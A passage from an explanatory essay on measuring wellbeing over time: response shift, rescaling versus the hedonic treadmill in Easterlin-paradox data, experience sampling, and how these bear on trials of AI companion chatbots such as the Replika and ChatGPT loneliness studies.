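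### Is it error or a real change?

In 2010 Peter Ubel, Peeters and Smith proposed abandoning the term "response shift". They objected that it lumps together measurement errors, such as recalibration, and causes of real changes in quality of life, such as emotional adaptation.

The man who took up wheelchair basketball and the woman whose pain rating fell after kidney stones could both count as response shift under the 1999 definition. A researcher who corrected both scores for response shift would remove a real improvement from the man's. Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues, in *Are They Really That Happy?*, tested for recalibration alone in people with lung disease or diabetes and found no sign of it.

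Reeve (2010), in *An opportunity to refine our understanding of "response shift"*, preferred to keep the term "response shift", which researchers already knew, and define it better. Ubel and Smith (2010), in *Why should changing the bathwater have to harm the baby?*, replied that the two sides agreed on much, including that the term describes the phenomenon badly.

Whether a change of priorities distorts a score depends largely on the questionnaire. Many health questionnaires add up items such as pain and mobility, giving each the same weight. Once a patient stops caring much about mobility, the total no longer reflects their quality of life in the same way. A question about how irritable or enthusiastic someone has felt does not have this problem. Blome and Augustin write that "feeling good is still feeling good," whatever the reason, and conclude that only recalibration biases direct measures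 of feeling.

By that reasoning, an AI user who comes to prefer quiet evenings to parties and enjoys life more has really benefited, and a mood questionnaire should show it. A loneliness scale is more vulnerable to error because several of its items concern particular features of a social life.

The later definitions partly answer Ubel's objection. In the model Vanier and colleagues propose, adaptation that changes quality of life itself counts as response shift only if it also changes how people answer at a given quality of life. As an example of adaptation without response shift, Sprangers and colleagues describe a mindfulness course that helps someone cope with exhaustion without changing what the fatigue scale means to them.

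### Two explanations of the Easterlin paradox

Economists have had a similar argument about the Easterlin paradox. At any one time, richer people and countries tend to be happier than poorer ones, yet happiness scores stay flat as economies grow. Some economists dispute the flat trend, but it appears in many countries. Richard Easterlin also noticed that people think they were less happy in the past, although their ratings of the present barely change from one decade to the next.

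American surveys from 1959 and 1964 used the Cantril ladder, on which 0 is the worst possible life and 10 is "the best possible life for you". People placed themselves at 6.58 on average in 1959 and at 6.81 in 1964. But in 1964 they remembered having stood at only 5.92 five years earlier. They felt that life had improved by 0.89 steps, while the ratings made at the time rose by only 0.23.

Easterlin's explanation is the hedonic treadmill, in which aspirations rise with incomes. When asked about the past, people judge their old income by today's aspirations and conclude that they must have been less happy. The rival explanation is that people became happier but also graded more strictly. They remember their old happiness correctly, but now give a 5.9 to a life they once would have given a 6.6.

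Prati and Senik express the difference in two equations. Let X be people's circumstances and S the standard, which rises as life improves. With the other symbols as before,

Treadmill: Rₜ = f(W(Xₜ, Sₜ))

Rescaling: Rₜ = f(W(Xₜ), Sₜ)

On the treadmill, people's standards help determine how happy they feel, so a rising standard makes them less happy in the same circumstances. Economists would say that the utility function, which turns circumstances into experienced happiness, changes over time. Under rescaling, happiness depends on circumstances alone, and the standard affects only how people report it. The reporting function changes instead, so people with a rising standard give lower scores to the same level of happiness.

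Flat scores fit both explanations. Low ratings of the past also fit both if people judge their old circumstances by today's aspirations, as Easterlin thought. We therefore can't tell from either flat scores or remembered ones which explanation is right. Prati and Senik work out how happiness would have changed if rescaling were the explanation.

### Rebuilding happiness from memories

Their model assumes that people fit the range from the worst to the best possible life onto the ten steps of the scale:

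Rₜ = (Wₜ − kₜ) / dₜ

They measure W in points on the scale people used in the first survey. The number k is how far the bottom of the scale has moved up since then, and d is the factor by which the scale has stretched. At the start, k is 0 and d is 1. If the whole scale later shifts up by two points, someone whose state is 8 will report 6. If the scale instead stretches by a tenth, the same person will report about 7.3.

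The remembered rating, M, applies the present scale to the previous state. It also contains a memory error m, the amount by which people underrate the past even when their scale has not changed:

Mₜ = (Wₜ₋₁ − kₜ) / dₜ − m

Subtracting one equation from the other removes k:

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + dₜ(Rₜ − Mₜ − m)

The stretch d is still unknown, so Prati and Senik consider two extreme cases. If the scale only shifts, d stays at 1 and the change in wellbeing is Rₜ − Mₜ − m. If the scale only stretches, the bottom stays fixed and Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ × Rₜ / (Mₜ + m). They call the resulting series the M-LINE. As long as the scale tends to rise when people feel better and fall when they feel worse, the true path lies between the two versions.

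To estimate m, they asked roughly 1,600 Americans to rate their lives and, two weeks later, to rate how their lives had been at the time of the first survey. Few people's standards change much in two weeks, so any gap between the two ratings should be mostly memory error. The remembered ratings were 0.12 points too low on average (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.17).

With Ana's ratings of 7, 7 and 8, a pure shift gives 7 + (7 − 8 − 0.12) = 5.88 for her wellbeing after a year, and a pure stretch gives 7 × 7 / 8.12 = 6.03. Her estimated loss is about a point either way. The 0.12 is a group average and a poor guide to any one person's memory, so in practice a researcher would apply these calculations to a whole sample.

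Prati and Senik applied the model to American surveys from 1959 to 2008, grouped into ten five-year periods:

| Average for the United States | 1959–63 | 1964–68 | 2004–08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder score given at the time | 6.59 | 6.81 | 7.11 |
| Index if the scale only shifted | 6.59 | 7.36 | 12.68 |
| Index if the scale only stretched | 6.59 | 7.43 | 17.21 |

The index can exceed 10 because it uses the 1959 scale for every year, and later generations had risen past the top of that scale. Ordinary scores rose by only half a point, and the apparent increases coincide with changes in the data source. The index roughly doubles in one version and grows about 2.6 times in the other, while income per person almost tripled. If rescaling fully explains why ordinary scores rose so little, the Easterlin paradox disappears.

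The size of the rise depends heavily on the memory error, because the calculation subtracts it at each of the nine steps. Prati and Senik tried values up to 0.6, five times their estimate, and still found a clear rise. But with a pure shift, an error of 0.6 would reduce the gain from about 6.1 points to 1.8, and an error of 0.8 would eliminate it.

They also assume that the error is the same over five years as over two weeks. To support this, they asked 557 people in the UK to recall their incomes from one and two years earlier, and the average error was about the same for both. But income is a fact, and people may misremember feelings differently. Theories of change are a particular worry because hardly anyone expects life to have improved in the past fortnight, but many people expect it to have improved in five years. A two-week test would not pick up the error this causes. The error also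 varies by place, and the two-week gap was more than three times as large in a South African sample.

### A pandemic and a war

Prati and Senik then looked at bad times, when the correction should work in the other direction. In Germany, people surveyed in 2020 rated their lives at 7.69, slightly higher than in any of the three years before. When asked in 2022 about each of those years, people gave 2020 only 6.58 and the earlier years between 7.17 and 7.29. The index therefore falls by 0.6 of a point in 2020. Major anxiety and depressive disorders rose by about 25% worldwide during the pandemic, which is one reason to believe the fall was real. But people looking back from 2022 knew that 2020 was the lockdown year and may have assumed they had been miserable.

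The French evidence is weaker. In 2020, people in France rated both their present lives and the previous year at 6.72 on average. The index falls by about a tenth of a point only because Prati and Senik subtract 0.12 for memory error. That year still stands out, because in every other year from 2016 to 2023 people rated the present higher than the year before. Then in 2021 people rated 2020 at 5.96, and the index jumped to about 7.1, well above its level before the pandemic. It seems unlikely that the French were so much happier in 2021 than in 2019. People probably remembered the lockdown as worse than they had found it at the time.

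The largest correction is for Ukraine. Average scores on the ladder were 4.66 in 2018 and 4.67 in 2023, after Russia's full-scale invasion. But in 2023 people rated their lives five years earlier at 6.56 on average. The index therefore falls to 3.26 if the scale only shrank and to 2.66 if it only shifted down. A large fall is plausible, but its size is uncertain because people at war may idealise the peace before it and because the two surveys questioned different people.

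### How much depends on assuming rescaling

Several tests suggest that the index captures something ordinary scores miss. In a UK panel of 990 people, a set of life events explained 2.8% of the variation in one-year changes in ordinary scores, and 10% to 11% of the variation in changes in the index. In German data from the 1980s, ordinary scores fell after people had a child, but the index rose. Changes in the index also predicted who would marry or have a child the following year better than changes in ordinary scores did.

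The index also matches people's own sense of change better than ordinary scores do. The UK participants said whether they were more or less satisfied than a year before, and their answers correlated at 0.34 with the change in ordinary scores and at 0.53 to 0.60 with the change in the index. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people gave the remembered rating and the direct judgement in the same survey. Someone who believes that having a baby must have made them happier will express that belief in both, whether or not it is true. The predictions of later marriages and births are better evidence because they concern what people went on to do.

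Many people report that their standards have changed. Among the American participants, 42% thought their idea of the best possible life had risen over five years and 20% thought it had fallen. About 30% reported no change at either end of the scale. In the UK panel, older people's scales shifted less than younger people's, so recalibration may be greater in a study with mostly young users than in a study of the general population.

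This evidence does not distinguish rescaling from the hedonic treadmill, and Prati and Senik do not claim that it does. Ordinary scores are accurate over time only if nobody rescales, and their index is accurate only if nobody adapts. They regard both assumptions as implausibly extreme and expect the truth to lie in between. The surveys do show flat scores and low ratings of the past, but the doubling of American happiness and the sizes of the falls in Germany, France and Ukraine follow only if people rescale and remember the past accurately.

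Fabian calls rescaling "scale norming" and concentrates on cases where the whole scale shifts. The Tongan migrants could be an example, since the top and bottom of their ladder may both have moved up when they migrated. Fabian concludes that such shifts undermine the use of life satisfaction scores to judge whether people's lives have improved. Prati and Senik are more hopeful because they think a survey can estimate the shift if it asks about the past. Their index tracks a population over time but does not correct for differences in how people grade, which researchers address with anchoring vignettes and calibration questions.

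A study of AI companions could easily add the necessary questions. Prati and Senik recommend asking people how satisfied they are now, then how satisfied they were a year ago. At least one survey should also ask about two weeks ago, to estimate the memory error. Suppose users averaged 7 at the start and 7 a year later, but now rated the start at 6. If only their standard changed, they gained 0.88 of a point over the year, after subtracting a memory error of 0.12. If they were instead on a hedonic treadmill, they gained nothing that lasted, and rated the past at 6 because they judged their old lives by what they had since come to expect.

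## The view that ordinary scores are reliable enough

Many researchers prefer to use plain scores. Correcting for rescaling can show that Americans' happiness has roughly doubled since 1959 or that it hasn't risen at all, depending on the assumptions. These researchers accept that some people's standards change, but expect the changes to be small compared with the real differences in people's lives. They also have evidence that scores track something real, because scores fall when people lose a job or a partner, and people who give low scores later behave differently from those who give high ones.

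### What people do after giving a low score

Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, compared people's satisfaction scores with their later behaviour. They used about 700,000 observations from annual surveys in Germany, the UK and Australia, in which people rated their satisfaction with their home, partner, job and health. They then checked who moved house, separated, changed jobs or went into hospital the following year. They call these "get-me-out-of-here actions", because people who leave a job or a partner are usually dissatisfied with it.

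In all three countries and all four areas of life, people with lower scores were more likely to leave. Each extra point of satisfaction went with a broadly similar fall in the chance of leaving. The relationship also held when the researchers compared people with themselves in other years and adjusted for changes such as a higher income or a new child.

A single satisfaction score predicted these actions better than a set of economic and social facts in nine of 12 comparisons, though often only slightly. For house moves in Germany, the model with the score explained 9.1% of the variation and the model with the other facts explained 8.9%. Compared with those facts, the score did best on British job changes (4.4% against 2.0%) and worst on Australian house moves (19.5% against 22.0%). Both models included each person's usual tendency to leave, their age and the survey year, so the score accounts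 for only part of the variation its model explained.

These results are good evidence that people don't pick their numbers at random, but much weaker evidence that their standards stay the same. If everyone began to grade their job one point more generously, the people with the lowest scores would still be the most likely to quit, and the scores would predict quitting as well as before. The adjustment for survey year would also remove any change that everyone shared.

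Kaiser also co-wrote *Evidence Against the Simple Validity of Life Satisfaction Scales* (Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues, 2024), which used long interviews to challenge standard assumptions, such as that the steps of the scale are equal in size.

Older experiments support the assumption that people space the points on a scale evenly. Prati and Senik describe one in which Bernard van Praag and colleagues asked people which ages count as young, somewhat young, middle-aged, somewhat old and old. People divided adult life into five equal intervals of 15 years. If they treat satisfaction the same way, moving from 3 to 4 means as much as moving from 7 to 8, and researchers can average the scores. But the intervals can change size while staying equal to each other. If people expected to live to 120, they would presumably make each interval longer, and a 60-year-old who had counted as old might then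 count as middle-aged.

### Whether people remember how their lives have gone

If standards changed a lot over ten years, people's memories of those years might not match the scores they gave at the time. Prati and Senik (2020), in *Feeling Good or Feeling Better?*, checked this with 11,056 Germans who had rated their life satisfaction every year from 2006 to 2016. In 2016, these people also chose which of nine simple line graphs, including a steady rise and a steady fall, best represented their past decade. For each graph, the researchers averaged the yearly scores of everyone who had chosen it. The averages were quite close to the chosen shapes, especially the steady ones. Prati and Senik took this as strong evidence that the scale is stable.

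The graphs test whether people remember the shape of their past, so this test could easily miss a small change in standards. If everyone had become half a point stricter over the decade, all nine average paths would tilt slightly downwards but still look much like the graphs.

Individual memories were also much less accurate than the averages. In a British panel, 20,269 people rated their satisfaction each year and said whether they were more satisfied, less satisfied or about the same as a year before. Their answers matched the change in their scores only 46% of the time. They did remember something, since people whose scores had risen were three times as likely to report a rise as a fall.

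Some mismatches arise because the British scale has only seven points. Someone who goes from 5.1 to 5.4 will answer 5 both times and can truthfully say that life has improved. But rounding should hide about as many declines as improvements, and when people reported a change that their scores didn't show, it was an improvement about twice as often as a decline.

The errors depended on how people felt when surveyed. Satisfied people exaggerated how much their lives had improved, and dissatisfied people exaggerated how much theirs had worsened. Prati and Senik told the Association for Psychological Science, in *Was I Happy Then?*, that people remember how they used to feel but "also tend to mix this memory with the way they currently feel".

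Plain scores avoid a problem with asking users at the end of a study whether life has improved since they got a chatbot, which is that the answers will partly reflect how satisfied users are that day. Researchers can instead compare a score recorded at the start with one recorded at the end. However, Prati and Senik have changed how they explain why people rate their past lower than they did at the time. In 2020 they treated it as a fault of memory, but in their later rescaling model they attribute most of the gap between the two ratings to people now judging by a stricter standard.

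### Two ways to detect a stretched scale

Researchers can also look for changes in the scale without asking anyone to remember anything. In the rescaling model, a person's score is Rₜ = (Wₜ − kₜ) / dₜ, where k is how far the scale has shifted and d is how far it has stretched. Suppose that losing a job lowers W by an amount E. The score then falls by

E / dₜ

The shift k cancels out because it is the same before and after the job loss. If unemployment hurts as much as it did 30 years ago but the scale has stretched, its measured effect will be smaller. A loss of 0.6 points on the original scale becomes 0.4 points on a scale that has stretched by 50%. Dividing the old effect by the new one gives the stretch, here 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5.

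Behaviour seems to offer a similar test. If the scale has stretched, one might expect a given difference in scores to predict a smaller difference in the chance of leaving a job or a partner, but this depends on how wellbeing affects leaving. In the table's two invented cases, the scale stretches to twice its length, so a score of 4 now stands for a wellbeing of 8. In the straight-line case, the chance of leaving starts at 50% and falls by 2 percentage points for each point of wellbeing. In the curved case, it halves whenever wellbeing doubles.

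| Case | Chance of leaving at a score of 4 | Chance of leaving at a score of 8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, original scale | 42% | 34% | 8 points |
| Straight line, stretched scale | 34% | 18% | 16 points |
| Curve, original scale | 25% | 12.5% | 12.5 points |
| Curve, stretched scale | 12.5% | 6.25% | 6.25 points |

The same stretch doubles the difference in one case and halves it in the other. Kaiser and Oswald found nearly straight lines with a slight curve, so it is hard to say which way a stretch would shift them.

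The prediction is even less certain if the scale stretches unequally. People might squeeze the lives they once rated from 0 to 5 into the range from 0 to 3, while using 8 to 10 as before. Each point at the bottom would then cover more wellbeing, and each point in the middle would cover less. In the test with life events, a job loss that takes someone from 7 to 6 on the old scale would look bigger on the new one, while a job loss that takes someone from 3 to 2 would look smaller.

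Divorce may also carry less stigma than it did in 1990, so people may leave marriages they would once have put up with. That could change the link between scores and separation even if everyone's standards stayed the same. Behaviour is therefore better evidence that scores contain information than it is evidence about whether the scale has stretched.

### Life events that seem to matter less

Harrison (2025), in *Scaling the Easterlin Paradox*, ran the test with five life events, using about 650,000 observations from the German panel between 1991 and 2022. The events were unemployment, separation, the death of a partner, starting a relationship and moving in with a partner. For each event, Harrison compared the one-year change in life satisfaction among people who went through it with the change among people who could have but didn't, then checked whether the effect differed between five-year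 periods.

The effects of unemployment and moving in together on satisfaction clearly shrank, and the effect of starting a new relationship probably shrank too. Unemployment lowered satisfaction by about 0.6 points in the early 1990s and by about 0.3 in recent years. The effects of separation and bereavement showed no clear change. The average effect across the five events, giving more weight to the more precise estimates, fell by about 35%.

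A stretched scale should shrink every effect by the same proportion, so the two events whose effects stayed stable count against this explanation. But the estimates for them are imprecise. The effect of bereavement in 2020–22 was an estimated 1.17 times its original size, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.63 to 1.72, which just includes a fall of 35% (0.65 times the original size).

The events may also have changed. Moving in together may be less of a milestone than it was in 1991, and losing a job may hurt less if more people have savings or access to counselling. Harrison tested some of these possibilities and found that the decline remained after adjusting for age, income and how common each event was. It also appeared when the analysis covered only the first time an event happened to someone. Harrison considers stretching the more plausible explanation but accepts that a fall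 in the true effects remains possible. The income result fits poorly with the usual theory of rescaling, in which people grade more strictly because rising prosperity raises their hopes. If that theory were right, adjusting for income should have removed much of the decline.

If the whole decline comes from stretching, the scale is now about 1.54 times as long as it was in the early 1990s (1 ÷ 0.65), and the average score of 7.4 would equal about 11 on the old scale. This figure also assumes that the scale has not shifted, which the test cannot check. If the bottom of the scale had dropped by about four points, Germans would be no happier than before. Harrison and Prati have since proposed the V-LINE, a new way to make past and present scores comparable, which Harrison presented in the Wellbeing Research Centre's *A changing wellbeing scale?* (2026).

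This is fairly good support for using plain scores in short studies. A stretch of 54% over roughly 28 years is about 1.5% a year. At that rate, someone whose wellbeing stayed at 7 would report 6.9 after a year, and the change over a month would be too small to matter. However, a chatbot might change its users' standards much faster than three decades of social change did.

### A null result from a small trial

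Most trials of AI chatbots rely on plain scores. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* is unusual in having a control group that used no chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned 183 people to talk to Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. On days 1, 7, 14 and 21, participants completed surveys that included the loneliness scale and an 18-item scale of social health with statements such as "I feel I belong in my community".

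Replika made no significant difference overall to people's social health, loneliness or relationships. But with about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison of final scores has a margin of error of about ±0.29 SD. If Replika reduced loneliness by 0.2 SD, which many psychologists would call a small but worthwhile effect, such a comparison would find no significant difference nearly three times out of four.

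Researchers can get a more precise estimate by adjusting for starting scores, because people who are lonely on day 1 tend to be lonely on day 21 as well. If the two scores correlate at 0.85, the margin shrinks to about 0.15 SD, and the trial would detect an effect of 0.2 SD nearly three times out of four. So the null result is good evidence against a large average effect in the scores but weak evidence against a small one. The much larger trial by Kirk and colleagues had a margin of only 0.05 SD for emotional health.

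An average of zero could also hide benefits for some people and harm to others. In the Replika trial, people with a stronger desire for company tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their relationships. The researchers measured this impact as the distance from a neutral answer of 4, so an answer of 2 (harmful) counted the same as a 6 (helpful).

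This pattern doesn't show that a humanlike chatbot has more influence, because the researchers did not randomly vary how human Replika seemed. People who were generally enthusiastic about the chatbot might have given higher ratings on both questions.

### Small differences and heavy users

The four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues was more than five times as large, with 981 people. The researchers asked participants to use GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

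Loneliness, measured on a scale from 1 to 4, differed only slightly between conditions. With daily use held constant, people who had the neutral voice ended 0.04 points less lonely than people who had text, and those who had the expressive voice ended 0.03 points less. People assigned to personal topics were 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their own. Scores varied between people with an SD of 0.77, so these differences are around 0.05 SD. The p-value for the neutral voice implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.07 points, and even the top of that range is less than a tenth of an SD.

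Holding daily use constant also weakens the benefit of random assignment. People talked to the expressive voice for an average of 6.2 minutes a day and used text for 4.4, so comparing people who used each for six minutes means comparing typical voice users with unusually keen text users. To find the full effect of giving people a voice chatbot, researchers should compare everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text, however long they used the chatbot.

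The finding about heavy use is harder to interpret. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier and socialised less at the end of the month, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. They were also more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and showed more signs of problematic use. Average use ranged from 1 to almost 28 minutes a day.

Participants decided for themselves how long to talk, so this doesn't show that long conversations made people lonelier. Someone whose partner moves out in the second week may become lonelier and start talking to the chatbot for half an hour a day to fill the evenings. Adjusting for loneliness at the start can't correct for this, because that person filled in the first survey before the partner left.

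Noise in the first survey creates a similar problem. Someone who is usually lonely might answer it after a good weekend and score 2.0 instead of their usual 2.5. If they then talk to the chatbot a lot and score 2.5 at the end, they will look like a heavy user who became lonelier, although their usual loneliness hasn't changed. Such errors largely cancel when researchers compare randomly assigned groups, but not when they compare heavy and light users if lonely people talk for longer, because adjusting for one noisy score removes only part of the initial difference in loneliness.

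Long conversations with AI might still do harm. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to talk for either five or thirty minutes a day and comparing the two groups' loneliness scores at the end.

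## The view that feelings should be sampled as they happen

To answer a life satisfaction question, Ana has to look back over months, decide which parts of her life count and fit the result into one number. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman thought people do this badly. In the 1990s he proposed that researchers instead collect ratings of single moments and add them up themselves.

### Adding up moments

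On this proposal, Ana's happiness in March is the average of how good or bad she felt at each moment of the month. Kahneman called this objective happiness. Ana still rates the moments, but a fixed rule combines her ratings, so her later opinion of the month makes no difference. Two hours at a 6 count twice as much as one hour at a 6, and a miserable evening counts the same on the 1st as on the 31st. The same rule applies when we add up a companion's effect month by month, as in the earlier example of a fading gain.

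The sum makes sense only if three conditions are met. Each rating has to cover everything that makes the moment good or bad, including dread of tomorrow. A 6 has to stand for the same feeling in March as in December, which again assumes a constant f. And someone has to decide how to weigh intensity against duration. The National Academies note that researchers have made little progress in comparing how much happier people are with how much longer they are happy.

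### Where memory departs from experience

In 1993 Kahneman, Barbara Fredrickson and colleagues had 32 men put a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14°C for 60 seconds. The long trial began with the same 60 seconds, then continued for another 30 while the water warmed to 15°C, which still hurt but a little less. Although the long trial involved more pain overall, 22 of the men chose it when they had to pick which trial to repeat.

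Kahneman and the physician Donald Redelmeier found something similar when they had 154 patients rate their pain every minute during colonoscopies that lasted between 4 and 69 minutes. The patients' later ratings of the whole examination correlated at about 0.67 with the average of the worst pain and the pain at the end, but at only 0.03 with the examination's length. Psychologists call the first finding the peak-end effect and the second duration neglect. Suppose two patients both reach a maximum pain of 8, but one finishes after 8 minutes with a pain of 7 and the other after 24 minutes with a pain of 1. Their peak-end averages are 7.5 and 4.5, so the second patient will probably remember the examination as less painful, even though it lasted three times as long.

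In 2003 Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Kahneman tested this in a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in place for up to three minutes at the end, which was uncomfortable but not very painful. These patients had longer examinations but rated them less unpleasant than the other patients did (4.4 against 4.9 out of 10), so the effect on memory was modest. If memories of whole months behave like memories of medical procedures, which these experiments cannot show, Ana might remember a companion that cheered her for three weeks as fondly as one that cheered her for three months.

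When people report their feelings over longer periods, they may stop consulting their memories of particular events. In 2002 Michael Robinson and Gerald Clore timed students as they reported their emotions over periods ranging from the present moment to several years. Students took longer to answer as the period grew, as one would expect if they were recalling episodes and averaging them, but their answers stopped slowing down once it reached several weeks. Robinson and Clore concluded that people had switched to answering from their beliefs about what they are generally like. Ana's report on the past three months might then depend mainly on whether she thinks of herself as a lonely person. The WHO-5 and the PHQ, which cover two weeks, may fall close to the point where people switch.

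### Prompts and reconstructed days

Experience sampling avoids most of this by asking people about their feelings as they have them. *The Role of Attention to Emotion in Recovery from Major Depressive Disorder* describes a typical procedure. The researchers divided the hours from 10 am to 10 pm into eight 90-minute windows, and a handheld device beeped at a random time in each. Participants had three minutes to start answering before the device recorded the prompt as missed. The 27 people in the analysis answered an average of 45 of the week's 56 prompts, or about 81%. Researchers now mostly use phones. A prompt might read "How lonely do you feel right now?", followed by questions about where the person is, what they are doing and who they are with.

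Random timing keeps people from preparing for a prompt and gives every part of the day the same chance of being sampled. If people chose when to report, they might do so mainly when they had something to complain about.

Frequent interruptions are a nuisance, so in 2004 Kahneman, the economist Alan Krueger and colleagues introduced a less disruptive alternative, the day reconstruction method, in a survey of 909 working women in Texas. People first divide the previous day into episodes and note when each began and ended. For each episode, they then record what they were doing and with whom, and rate how strongly they felt various emotions. Researchers weight each episode by its length. Going through the day in order is supposed to help people recall specific feelings before they fall back on general beliefs, though they still rely on a day-old memory.

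Researchers can also use reconstructed days to calculate the share of time a person was mostly unhappy. They then don't have to assume that the step from 3 to 4 on a rating scale equals the step from 7 to 8, but, as the National Academies point out, they lose information about how bad the unhappy time was.

Sampling has produced some of the better evidence for adaptation. In a study by George Loewenstein and Peter Ubel that the National Academies cite, dialysis patients and healthy people recorded their moods over a week, and the two groups' moods differed only slightly. The comparison did not require patients to remember life before their illness. But the patients could have been using a more generous standard for a good mood, so the study does not rule out recalibration.

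### From prompts to averages

Researchers usually average the answers within each day, then average the days. Suppose Ana answers eight prompts on Saturday, with a mean of 8, and two on Monday, with a mean of 4. Pooling all ten answers gives 7.2, but averaging the two days gives 6 because both days get equal weight. More prompts also reduce noise. If Ana's momentary ratings vary with an SD of 1.5 points, the average of 45 independent answers has a standard error of 1.5 ÷ √45, or about 0.22 points. The real error is larger because a person's mood at 3 pm resembles their mood at 2 pm.

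Repeated measurement also lets researchers separate two questions that a single survey runs together. One is whether heavy users are lonelier than light users, and the other is whether the same person is lonelier on days of heavy use. A common model is

Rᵢₜ = a + b·X̄ᵢ + w·(Xᵢₜ − X̄ᵢ) + uᵢ + eᵢₜ

R is person i's loneliness on day t, X is the minutes they spent with a chatbot that day, and X̄ᵢ is their daily average. The between-person effect b comes from comparing people with each other, and the within-person effect w comes from comparing different days for the same person. u is whatever else makes this person more or less lonely than others, e is noise, and a is a constant.

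The two effects can have opposite signs. Suppose Ana talks to her AI companion for an average of 10 minutes a day and has a mean loneliness score of 30 out of 100, while Ben averages 60 minutes a day and has a mean score of 50. Each is 2 points less lonely on days when they talk for 10 minutes longer than usual. Then w is −0.2 points per minute, but b is +0.4, because Ben's mean score is 20 points higher than Ana's and he talks for 50 minutes more. The companion would seem to increase loneliness if judged by b alone and to reduce it if judged by w alone.

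*Objective risk and protective factors for momentary and daily loneliness* applied a model like this to phone and activity data. People who spent more time interacting socially were less lonely than others, and they were also less lonely at times when they had interacted more than usual for them. People who spent more time on instant messaging were lonelier than those who spent less.

Neither effect is necessarily causal. Ana may talk to the companion for longer when she has a free evening, and the free evening itself may improve her mood. Subtracting her average also removes anything that changes slowly. Researchers can estimate w from a week of data, but they cannot tell whether a year of chatting has raised her average loneliness from 30 to 40.

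### What a sum of moments leaves out

Memory is a better guide than sampled feelings for some purposes. In 2003 Derrick Wirtz, Justin Kruger and colleagues asked students to predict how they would feel on a spring-break holiday, sampled their feelings while they were away, and asked them afterwards how it had been. The students remembered both more pleasure and more unpleasantness than they had reported at the time. Their remembered experience, rather than their sampled experience, directly predicted whether they wanted to take a similar holiday again.

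A company that wants to predict who will renew a subscription should therefore ask users what they remember, but memory isn't necessarily the better measure of how good the product is for them. The men who chose to repeat the longer cold-water trial also relied on memory, and that trial involved more pain.

People may also care about how their lives go as a whole. Training for a marathon or raising a small child involves many tiring hours, and people who choose such things are not necessarily mistaken about their own happiness. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman gave up the idea that wellbeing consists only of momentary feelings, because it ignores the goals people set themselves, and argued for considering both feelings and judgements.

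Prompts can also miss important moments. The National Academies mention that spikes of grief after the death of a child may not show up in sampled data. With one random prompt every 90 minutes, half an hour of despair has about a one in three chance of being sampled. Momentary ratings also mostly reflect what a person is paying attention to at the time. If Ana is absorbed in a conversation with her companion when the phone beeps, she is unlikely to be thinking about the friends she no longer sees.

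### How sampled scores drift

Momentary ratings need little memory, but people still have to turn a feeling into a number, and answering the same question repeatedly can change how they do it. Shrout, Stadler and colleagues (2018), in *Initial Elevation Bias in Subjective Reports*, showed that people tend to report more distress the first time they answer. The researchers randomly assigned people to start the same survey on different dates, so that first-time and repeat respondents answered on the same day.

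In the first experiment, law graduates and their partners kept diaries around the bar examination. A week after they had all sat the exam, graduates answering for the first time reported 0.84 SD more morning anxiety than graduates who had been answering for six weeks. Only 23 couples started that day, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The effect was smaller in a second experiment, where students facing a science exam reported 0.56 SD more morning anxiety in their first diary entry, and smaller still in surveys two months apart (0.15 to 0.29 SD). Positive moods were usually less affected.

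Later tests have produced conflicting results about how common the problem is. Anvari, Efendic and colleagues (2023), in *Bias in Self-Reports*, ran three experiments with 5,285 people recruited online. First-time respondents reported more anxiety than people who had answered the day before (0.33 SD). They also scored higher on a depression questionnaire, the PHQ-8, than people who had first completed it two weeks earlier (0.13 SD). In another experiment, one group had completed an earlier survey without the anxiety questions, so both groups saw those questions for the first time on the same day, and the difference in anxiety disappeared. People therefore seem to answer differently because they have seen the questions before, rather than because taking part in a study calms them down.

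By contrast, *Little Evidence for Consistent Initial Elevation Bias in Self-Reported Momentary Affect* (2022) combined seven experience-sampling studies and found average effects between −0.05 and 0.14 SD. Anvari and colleagues point out that real changes in mood could have masked the bias, because these studies did not randomise when people started. But Ruben Arslan and colleagues did randomise this in a diary experiment with more than 1,200 German women, and they also found no elevation. Life satisfaction ratings may be less vulnerable, since an online experiment with 3,329 people found no strong elevation in them.

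Even the smaller estimates could mislead a study of new chatbot users. If people fill in the PHQ-8 on the day they get the chatbot and again two weeks later, their scores might fall by 0.13 SD because the questions have become familiar. Shrout and colleagues suggest discarding the first reports or letting people practise beforehand. For a trial of a companion chatbot, that would mean several days of prompts before anyone starts chatting.

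One objection to sampling feelings as they happen is that repeated questions may change the feelings. *Does repeatedly reporting positive or negative emotions in daily life* tested this by having people report positive, negative or neutral states for seven days. Their ratings did not systematically rise or fall over the week. Longer studies could still have such an effect.

Boredom with repeated prompts is better documented. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (Stone, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes data from 706 adults whose answers became 32% faster over a week. Some of that speedup is useful practice, but in another study the share of suspiciously fast answers rose from 3% to 8% over 49 prompts.

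Missed prompts distort the results more when they depend on mood. Suppose Ana spends half her time at a mood of 8 and half at a mood of 4, so her true average is 6. If she answers 90% of prompts when she feels good and 60% when she feels bad, her recorded average is 6.4. AI products could make this worse, because someone chatting with an AI companion already has the phone in hand. Ana may answer nearly every prompt that arrives during a conversation and miss those that arrive while she is out, so her responses would overstate how much of her time she spends with the companion.

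Stone and colleagues warn that recalibration can affect momentary scales too. They describe research in which people, as they worked through a questionnaire, came to need stronger feelings of anxiety before they would call themselves anxious. If Ana gets used to instant replies, she might rate a quiet half-hour 40 for loneliness when she once would have rated it 20, although it feels the same. Sampling removes errors of long-term memory and the problem of how to weigh the parts of a life, but it doesn't remove recalibration.

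### Relief after each session

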